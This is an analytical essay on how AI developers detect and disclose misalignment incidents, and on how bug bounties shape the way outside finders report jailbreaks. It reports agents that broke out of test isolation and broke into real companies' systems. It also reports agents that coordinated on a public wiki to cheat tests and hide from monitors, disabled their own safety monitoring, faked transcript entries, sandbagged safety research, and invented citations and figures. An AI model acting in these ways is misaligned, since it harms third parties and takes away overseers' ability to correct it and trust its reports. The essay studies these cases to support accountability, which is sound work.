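Publication came eight weeks after the late-May sighting. The break-in hadn't happened yet at the time of that sighting, but agents were already escaping their isolation and coordinating, a flaw worth reporting in itself. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and left out the warnings of May and June, which it made public in August. Its account suggests that staff failed to pass a warning to executives, not that executives hid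 one.

Outsiders have only that account to rely on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But the terms of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excluded OpenAI's own investigation, so METR did not check when OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. Hugging Face could dispute the July 20 date because it took part in that exchange, but nobody outside OpenAI is in a position to challenge its account of what its staff knew in May.

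### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23, two days after the announcement, and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. By July 24, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular.

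In one incident, Claude got into a company's database. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice. It notified the organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. Neither of the two organizations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic therefore disclosed break-ins that might otherwise never have become known, which is better evidence that a developer is willing to disclose than OpenAI's announcement is.

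The review had missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of activity, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic published the fourth incident on September 9. It has not said exactly when in August it found the incident, so publication took between nine days and nearly six weeks.

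Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the setup was more at fault than the models. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, as they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself may have done so by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic also disclosed that another model had deleted a victim's records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

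Anthropic says its first explanation was flawed because the company wanted to disclose quickly and took Claude's stated beliefs at face value. Both reasons are credible, but the first version was also more flattering, and Anthropic had used it to contrast its incidents with OpenAI's. A quick disclosure gives others an early warning, but its diagnosis deserves little weight until the company has tested it.

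In October Anthropic reported less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The two months include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip, so they don't show how long the company knew about it before reporting it.

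### The wiki incident

On May 24, 2026, AI agents began posting lists of links on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had assigned them ordinary web searches. They used the wiki as a message board to share advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. A moderator began cleaning up on June 2. According to Willison's timeline, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning in ZZZ. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

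The public learned of this after researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on September 4. Reuters reported the story. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

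OpenAI did not say when it had found out. The researchers noticed that visitors linked to OpenAI had viewed the wiki shortly before the activity stopped, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI kept quiet for about 11 weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but would not say when.

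OpenAI argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting them. The first point is partly right. In August, METR mentioned that, according to researchers it spoke to, the models had been creating unauthorized message boards since at least May. But that remark did not disclose that agents had overrun somebody else's website. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, adds that the case shows such behavior can arise from harmless tasks, whereas the Hugging Face agents had been told to hack something.

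If the researchers and employees are right, this is the clearest case of concealment in the record. It may also have delayed other companies in checking their own agents. Anthropic started its review within two days of hearing about Hugging Face, so news of the wiki in late June might have prompted developers to start theirs before the July break-in. They might also have ignored it, since vandalism on a dormant wiki is much less alarming than a break-in.

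### Disclosures that no outsider forced

OpenAI responded to the criticism by publishing a framework for reporting misalignment on September 16, along with six reports, and also began rolling out a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

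Two of the reports concern notes that models wrote for themselves during training. An unreleased version of Astra wrote 27 instructions to disregard its normal constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote reminders to conceal mistakes from its overseer. In a third report, another model used exposed credentials without permission to look for earnings figures in a California county, failed to find them and made some up. In a fourth, a model had solved a problem by itself but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded one. In the remaining cases, agents passed messages through Artifactory or shared files on public websites.

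Outsiders could not have discovered most of this. The reports are less useful for judging scale, because OpenAI gave a count for Astra's notes but said only that Sol's occurred "many" times. They can also arrive late. OpenAI reported the earliest invented citation 11 months after it appeared in October 2025. The framework is voluntary, so the company still chooses which cases to publish, though it has continued to disclose unflattering ones. In October 2026 it revealed that its agents had switched off the system that monitored them for misbehavior (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*).

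A more embarrassing disclosure followed in November, in OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To investigate, researchers gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other, without disclosing that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company could not find the exact cause. OpenAI was already selling Astra and had called it its most aligned model. Publishing the result gave critics evidence to use against the company and could deter customers who want a model they can trust with research.

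Anthropic has also voluntarily disclosed failures that only its own staff could have found. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company undid three days of training in February because a model had learned to game its rewards. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for faults. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

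These disclosures count against the prediction that developers will hide any flaw that outsiders can't find. They also have some commercial value. Both companies recruit researchers who care about safety, and after a summer of break-ins both had reason to show that they were looking for problems. Admitting a fault in training is also less risky than admitting harm to an identifiable victim, who might sue.

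### What outside reviewers add

An outside reviewer can correct a company's first account. In July, OpenAI said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would reject them unless they had been obtained in the intended way. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the break-in. METR also reported that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

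METR also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes it found were small, obvious experiments. But companies rely on these records to learn what their models did, so more convincing fakes could keep them from discovering an incident at all.

OpenAI decided what the reviewers could see. It limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network on July 19. The reviewers spent six days on site. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, then added more when METR pointed out gaps, for a total of about 1,300. The reviewers could not read them all themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that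 it had lied to them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. These redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the internal model that led the attack. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It cited intellectual property as the reason in both cases.

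METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on companies for access and want to stay in their "good graces". He would prefer dozens of investigators with no such relationship and as much time as they need.

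Anthropic has agreed to broader terms, closer to what METR wants, for METR's investigation of the company's four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would also trace the behavior to its origin in training and judge whether the planned repairs would work, which could take weeks or months.

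Reviewers can also tell readers whether the evidence a company withholds is more or less favorable than what it publishes. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think less of the company's monitoring, so someone reading only that version would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring.

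In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take METR's judgment on trust.

### Reasons for withholding details

Anthropic said it removed that evidence because it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since a description of how to speed up AI research would be useful to every rival. But Anthropic would want to protect such a secret even if safety were not at stake, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Unlike most reasons for secrecy, this one also has no obvious end date.

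Secrecy is easier to defend when it protects victims or allows time for a patch. Anthropic released only one of its transcripts, with light redactions, because the others could expose the organizations involved. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that agents had taken control of Artifactory, and told the program's maker, JFrog, about a vulnerability the next day. It described the incident publicly later, as is usual in coordinated disclosure.

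Fear of lawsuits probably also discourages disclosure, though companies rarely cite it. OpenAI describes the security company CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can keep findings out of court. OpenAI still published a long, detailed report, but outsiders can't know what, if anything, the report left out because of the arrangement.

None of these reasons justifies hiding for months that an incident happened. Announcing that its agents had overrun a public wiki would not have revealed how OpenAI trains models or endangered anyone. The lack of an industry reporting standard, which OpenAI complained about, explains why companies' disclosures are inconsistent, but it did not prevent OpenAI from disclosing the incident.

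### Failing to detect and failing to disclose

| Case | When it happened | When the developer recognized it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21, after the victim's own announcement |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | July 24 | July 27, with one organization still unreached on July 30 | July 30 |
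| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Unclear | About two months after the event | October 9 |
| Wiki incident | May 24–July 2, 2026 | Probably by June 22, according to researchers | Unclear | September 5, after researchers published |

Most of the delay in disclosing the break-ins came before the companies knew about them. Anthropic admits that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and OpenAI had not applied its monitors to the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. These look like oversights, since both companies were monitoring other work. But the timeline would look the same if a company preferred not to know, so a company that detects a break-in late deserves only partial credit for disclosing it quickly.

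Detection may also become harder. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor classified the model's actions as harmless because the model claimed to be in a simulation. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI models that escaped their test environments mostly to announce that they had finished a task. He points out that models that escaped for other reasons might have gone unnoticed. A developer could therefore publish fewer incidents each year, without hiding any, while its models' behavior got worse.

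Nor can anyone calculate how often developers conceal flaws by counting the cases that became public. Let *d* be the number of cases that developers disclosed themselves, *e* the number they concealed and outsiders exposed, and *p* the chance that outsiders expose a concealed case. Developers then concealed about *e*/*p* cases in total, and the share of known flaws that they concealed is

(*e*/*p*) / (*d* + *e*/*p*).

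If the public record shows nine voluntary disclosures and one exposure, the estimated share of cases that developers hid depends almost entirely on *p*, the fraction of hidden cases that outsiders expose. If outsiders expose half, developers hid about two of 11 cases, or 18 percent. If outsiders expose one in 20, developers hid about 20 of 29, or 69 percent.

Nobody knows *p*, and it surely varies. The wiki agents left thousands of edits on a public website, yet their activity stayed out of the news for more than three months. The message board inside Artifactory left nothing an outsider could have found. To measure concealment, an auditor would need to randomly sample a developer's internal incident records and check how many of those cases the company had made public. Even that would miss anything staff never wrote down.

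## What outside finders do with a flaw, and what bounties change

Developers have less chance of hiding a flaw if the outsiders who find it are likely to expose it. A finder can publish the flaw, report it to the developer, sell it or keep it secret. Someone who reports a flaw can usually still publish it later, but someone who publishes first has little left to sell, because the developer will try to block the method. Bug bounties, which pay finders for valid reports, are meant to make reporting the most attractive choice, but they work much better on some finders than on others.

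### What different finders want

An academic needs publications, and a paper about a new jailbreak helps her career whether or not she tells the developer first. Warning the developer takes time and may spoil her work, since she can't rerun her tests once the developer has changed a hosted model. She could also lose her account or face a lawsuit. Selling the method would earn her money but would probably stop her from publishing. She may also keep a jailbreak to herself because she needs it for another experiment.

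A security company makes money when customers notice its skill, so it usually does best by reporting a flaw, waiting for the repair and then publishing an account under its own name. Publishing early could offend AI developers, who are possible customers. But some security companies have a commercial reason to delay reporting. A company that tests clients' systems can reuse an unreported method in paid work, and one that sells filters can advertise that it blocks an attack its competitors miss.

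Hobbyists mostly want enjoyment and recognition. Posting a jailbreak on social media takes a minute and brings immediate attention, while a private report may sit in a queue for weeks. They may also keep a jailbreak to themselves because they like using the model without its restrictions. A bounty could persuade hobbyists more easily than academics, because hobbyists lose little by staying quiet until the developer fixes the flaw.

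A criminal gains most by keeping the flaw secret and using it. Publishing it would destroy its value, and reporting it would mean dealing with a company that might ask who he is. Using it carries some risk too, because a hosted model's developer has records of what users ask and may notice the attack. A bounty is unlikely to persuade him to report the flaw, but it can still hurt him by giving someone else a reason to find and report it.

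### What finders have done

Some of the best evidence on academics comes from security research. The latest version of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents capable of breaking into computer systems by themselves. In nine of them (17 percent), the researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards to get their agent to work, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer. Researchers on three other papers had chosen a model because its safeguards were weak.

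Some of these researchers did report other problems. The one team that discovered a new vulnerability in ordinary software reported it to the vendor, and three teams told AI developers about dangerous abilities they had seen in models. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers have come to see bypassing safeguards as a normal by-product of their work rather than something to report.

Nine papers is a small sample. If a quarter of such researchers normally reported a bypass, there would be a 7.5 percent chance that none of nine did (0.75 to the ninth power). Some may also have told the developer without mentioning it in print, and Happe and Cito say they are pointing out a gap in reporting, not accusing the researchers. Their sample excludes papers mainly about a jailbreak, whose authors have more reason to see the jailbreak as a finding.

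Conferences may have more influence over academics than bounties do. Six leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, and four of them require or encourage coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in some circumstances. Happe and Cito want researchers to disclose bypassed safeguards too. If conferences required this, developers would get the reports without paying for them, and researchers who didn't send the developer a few emails would risk having their papers rejected.

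Hobbyists who find a flaw often publish it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with unusually strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed these safeguards and later published the model's supposed internal instructions, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Anthropic replied that Pliny's examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Schneier (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

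The two sides may mean different things by a jailbreak. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user could get past some refusals without obtaining anything dangerous. The post brought Pliny attention either way. Anthropic has partly adapted to people publishing jailbreaks. Since May 2025 it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people notice on social media and that reveal information about biological threats (Anthropic (2025)), so the company can learn of a jailbreak even if the person who found it never reports it.

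A report from Amazon researchers had far greater consequences. They found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report, and on June 12 it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

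Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code, so it regarded the bypass as minor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although government researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

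Losing a flagship model for almost three weeks costs a developer far more than any bounty. The case gives developers a strong reason to hear about flaws before governments do, and to agree with governments beforehand on which flaws are serious. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it also opened a channel for outside reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

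### Whether there is a market in model flaws

Brokers have long bought and sold exploits for ordinary software. For model flaws, the buyers that publish prices are mainly AI developers and the contests they sponsor. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also runs a bounty called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' models. There is little evidence that brokers or criminals pay for jailbreaks, and there are no reliable prices to show how much a developer would have to offer to outbid them.

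The largest documented sum is $300,000, offered by Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 it opened a prompt injection contest with that amount in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Contestants attack AI agents in simulated environments, with new scenarios each week. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign nondisclosure agreements.

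A black market in jailbreaks might stay small even if people wanted one. The developer of a hosted model can block a method for every user at once, so a buyer can't know how long it will last. A careful buyer would also want to see the method before paying, and would then have no need to pay. Many people who want a model to ignore its rules can instead use one with weaker safeguards. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, contestants often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes but needed many hours to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

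Flaws in agents are probably worth more. Hidden instructions that make a popular assistant forward its users' email would give a thief other people's data, much as an ordinary software exploit does. If a serious trade in model flaws develops, it will probably start with flaws like this one.

### What the bounties cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay for reports of some model flaws, but only OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks, and they do so in private programs.

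| Bounty | What it pays for | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, ways around account restrictions | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set of dangerous biology questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | New universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Accepted or invited applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
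| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of private data, theft of a model's parameters | $20,000 | The public |

The figures for Anthropic and Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticizes all three companies. Google's payments depend on both the product and the flaw. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $15,000 for a flaw that leaks sensitive data in its flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 in lesser ones.

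OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty on March 25 for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It excludes jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or facts that anyone could look up. A finder who shows a direct path to user harm and a specific way to fix it may still get a reward, decided case by case. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend remedies to earn the top reward of $7,500. Meeting that standard is hard for someone who can't see how the model works inside.

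OpenAI pays much more for ordinary security vulnerabilities. In November 2026 it raised the highest base reward for critical vulnerabilities in its main products to $30,000, with up to $100,000 for exceptional findings and as much as $172,000 once bonuses are added (Pogorelec 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anyone who can look for both kinds of problem would sensibly spend her time on the software.

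For hijacked agents, OpenAI also requires that the attack work at least 50 percent of the time. The rule keeps its analysts from spending time on flukes, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. Suppose hidden instructions in an email succeed only 10 percent of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends the same person seven such emails has a 52 percent chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.9⁷). An attacker who sends one email each to 10,000 people would succeed about 1,000 times.

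*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* treats the 50 percent rule as applying to every submission. OpenAI's announcement applies it only to these hijacking and data-leak attacks, and the program's rules, as the post quotes them, also allow less reliable attacks "if the result is still high impact". The rule is therefore less strict than the post suggests, but the finder, who has the least data about a rare flaw, still has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

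OpenAI's biology bounty began in July 2025 as a short contest covering only ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten dangerous questions in a set, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts (OpenAI (2025)). By April 2026, the contest had five questions and covered GPT-5.5 in one desktop program. OpenAI still offered the $25,000 prize but had dropped the $10,000 one, and it could give smaller awards at its discretion, according to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). On July 9, 2026, OpenAI made the program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI (2026)).

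Anthropic's maximum reward for jailbreaks also rose, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025. The company excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements from its separate, public security bounty, and asks people to report these by email instead (Anthropic).

Other developers have offered less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for model flaws. Meta had one, but it covered only privacy and security problems such as extracting a model's training data.

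### Whether a prize is worth the work

Suppose a freelance researcher who normally earns $60 an hour expects to spend 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. Her time is worth $6,000, so she breaks even on a $50,000 prize if she has a 12 percent chance of winning it. At the old prize of $25,000, she needed a 24 percent chance. For OpenAI's top safety reward of $7,500, she would need 80 percent. A $250 reward would pay for only about four hours of her work, even if she were certain to get it.

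Competition makes these odds harder to reach. Under the GPT-5.5 rules, only the first person to succeed won the full prize. If nine equally able people compete for one prize, each has at most about an 11 percent chance of winning. A $50,000 prize then wouldn't pay for 100 hours of anyone's time, even if one of them was sure to find a jailbreak.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers give some idea of an outsider's real odds of success. The classifiers are filters, trained on written rules, that block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype privately, and 183 of them spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it over two months (Anthropic). That is about 16 hours per person, and at $60 an hour the participants' time would have been worth $180,000 in total. To succeed, someone had to get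 detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method, and nobody did.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public test with eight levels. It drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

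If each winning team had been one person, about 1.2 percent of participants would have won. At those odds, a $50,000 prize is worth about $590 on average, or ten hours of the freelancer's time. The vetted specialists in a private program should have better odds than the public, many of whom may have tried the test only briefly. But the specialists' odds would have to be ten times better for 100 hours of work to pay off.

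The public test was a cheap way for Anthropic to test the filters, because hundreds of people worked on it and Anthropic paid only the winners. Anthropic also learned more than it could have from its own measurements, in which the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent (Anthropic). A low average can hide one method that works nearly every time, and participants in the public test found such a method.

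Many finders take part for reasons other than money, which helps explain why developers can pay so little. The best performer in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contests also offer rankings, training certificates and sometimes invitations to paid work. This supply of enthusiasts may not last. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He said the community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if his company had not worked to keep it engaged. He has a business interest in saying so, but his account is plausible because harder work for the same prize lowers the hourly return.

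Bounties can also cover a wider range of flaws. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes the event. A panel of the institute's representatives judged the reports and paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or hazards. This criterion followed Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw. A company selling a popular product might find such reports harder to accept, because correcting a document would not satisfy the customers whom the flaw affects.

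### Low pay and narrow scope

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* cites OpenAI's safety bounty as a sign that such programs achieve little. According to the paper, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports since starting the program in July 2025, and the average reward over the latest three months was $250, the minimum.

The start date is misleading, since OpenAI launched the public program in March 2026. The date may be that of the first biology bounty, which opened in July 2025, or Bugcrowd, which hosts the program, may have counted a private trial. The post lists the biology prize as $25,000, so it probably dates from before July 9, 2026. If so, the six rewards took at most about three and a half months, not a year.

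The other two figures are plausible but unconfirmed. A few days after the launch, DIGIT found that Bugcrowd listed two rewards averaging $500. If $250 is the minimum, a three-month average of $250 means every recent reward was exactly that amount. Both reports can be right only if the two early rewards were more than three months old when the post's author checked, which would have been around the beginning of July.

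Even on the corrected dates, the program paid for only about two reports a month. OpenAI's security bounty had made 417 awards in roughly three years, or about 12 a month, with recent awards averaging $591. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it may also be that few people know about the program or that OpenAI defines valid flaws narrowly to save money. Excluding jailbreaks could by itself explain much of the difference, because they are the flaws outsiders can most easily look for.

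OpenAI has defended this exclusion since it started its security bounty in 2023, arguing that model safety issues are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly and that investigating them takes a lot of specialist research (TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). The argument has some merit, because a company that paid for every wording that produced a forbidden answer could pay thousands of times for one weakness. But OpenAI and Anthropic both buy universal jailbreaks in their private programs, so they evidently think some are worth paying for. Anthropic also blocked the technique in Amazon's report within three weeks. The argument is a better reason to pay once for each underlying weakness, as Anthropic's security bounty already does for software, than to pay nothing.

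Narrow scope also leaves out harms that involve no attacker. Someone who noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 would have had trouble meeting the terms of any of these bounties, because they would have had no exploit or specific fix to offer. Complaining in public is still the obvious choice for that kind of flaw, and it worked within days for GPT-4o.

A finder can also do everything right and earn nothing because the developer already knew about the flaw. Google doesn't reward issues it knows about, and Anthropic pays only for the first report of each issue. Anthropic warns in its terms that it is working on a broad fix for one group of problems in Claude Code, its programming tool, and will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. These rules are reasonable, because otherwise a finder could tell friends to submit the same bug. But outsiders can't check whether a developer already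 knew, and a finder who suspects it didn't may publish the next flaw instead of reporting it.

The developers have addressed pay mainly by offering more. Besides doubling the biology prize, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its security reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. It applied the new rates to reports still awaiting an award and paid the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Researchers therefore have less reason to hold back a report in the hope of a higher reward.

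### Secrecy

A bounty can require the finder to keep her work secret. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty makes "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" confidential. An academic who wins can't publish the winning work, so the prize may be worth much less than $50,000 to her. These programs will therefore attract hobbyists and paid professionals more than the university researchers who are best placed to explain why a method works.

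It is easy to justify keeping a method secret if it could help someone make a biological weapon, particularly if the developer can't fully block it. There seems to be less reason for a confidentiality agreement to also cover whether anyone succeeded or how long the repair took. Without that information, customers can't tell whether a prize went unclaimed because the model was robust or someone won it in secret.

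Anthropic's public security bounty is less restrictive, but it still gives the company control over timing. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, and it promises not to stop them from reporting similar problems to other companies. But it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission, and its terms set no deadline for giving it. A finder who accepts those terms can no longer threaten to publish without the company's permission, and that threat is what makes a 90-day deadline effective.

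Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, a finder who reports a method confidentially may get a slower repair than one who posts it online. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. On the last measure, a method that "is kept confidential by a trusted reporter" scores zero, while a public one gets the highest score (Anthropic). This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but Anthropic also proposes to use the ratings to decide how urgently to respond. It could avoid the problem by scoring confidential reports as if the method were about to become public, and it already allows itself to raise a rating at its discretion.

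Developers can also reward finders with recognition. OpenAI will name finders in its public advisories if they ask (OpenAI). But those advisories accompany CVE numbers, which jailbreaks don't get, so a hobbyist who wants credit for a jailbreak still has to get it on social media.

### Floods of AI-written reports

AI tools have made it much easier to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose a company receives 20 valid and 80 invalid reports a month, and an analyst spends two hours on each. That comes to ten hours per valid report. If invalid reports rise to 980, it comes to 100 hours, and people who report real flaws wait far longer for an answer.

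Higher rewards can attract more bad reports. If a generated report costs its sender $1 and has one chance in 1,000 of earning a bounty, a $250 reward returns 25 cents on average, less than the report cost to send. A $5,000 reward returns $5 on average. A company that raises its rewards therefore also needs to make bad reports more expensive to send or cheaper to reject.

Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unverified reports written by AI. OpenAI pays a bonus for high-quality reports, including those with a reliable demonstration. It pays larger bonuses to finders who reach the higher tiers of its loyalty program. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into public and private programs in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

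A demonstration is a good way to screen reports of software flaws, because an analyst can run the code and see whether it works, but it is less reliable for models, whose outputs vary from run to run. That variation is the best argument for OpenAI's 50 percent rule, which lets an analyst reach a decision after a few tries.

Private programs avoid most of the flood, but they also shut out newcomers. Anthropic said it made its 2025 jailbreak bounty invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. It looked for people with experience of testing models, so the Melbourne lawyer might not have got in. Gray Swan's new contest platform keeps beginners' challenges open all year and invites those who do well to paid testing. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that developers let applicants without credentials show what they can do in a test environment and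 use a language model to grade the attempts.

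## Legal and account protection for outside researchers

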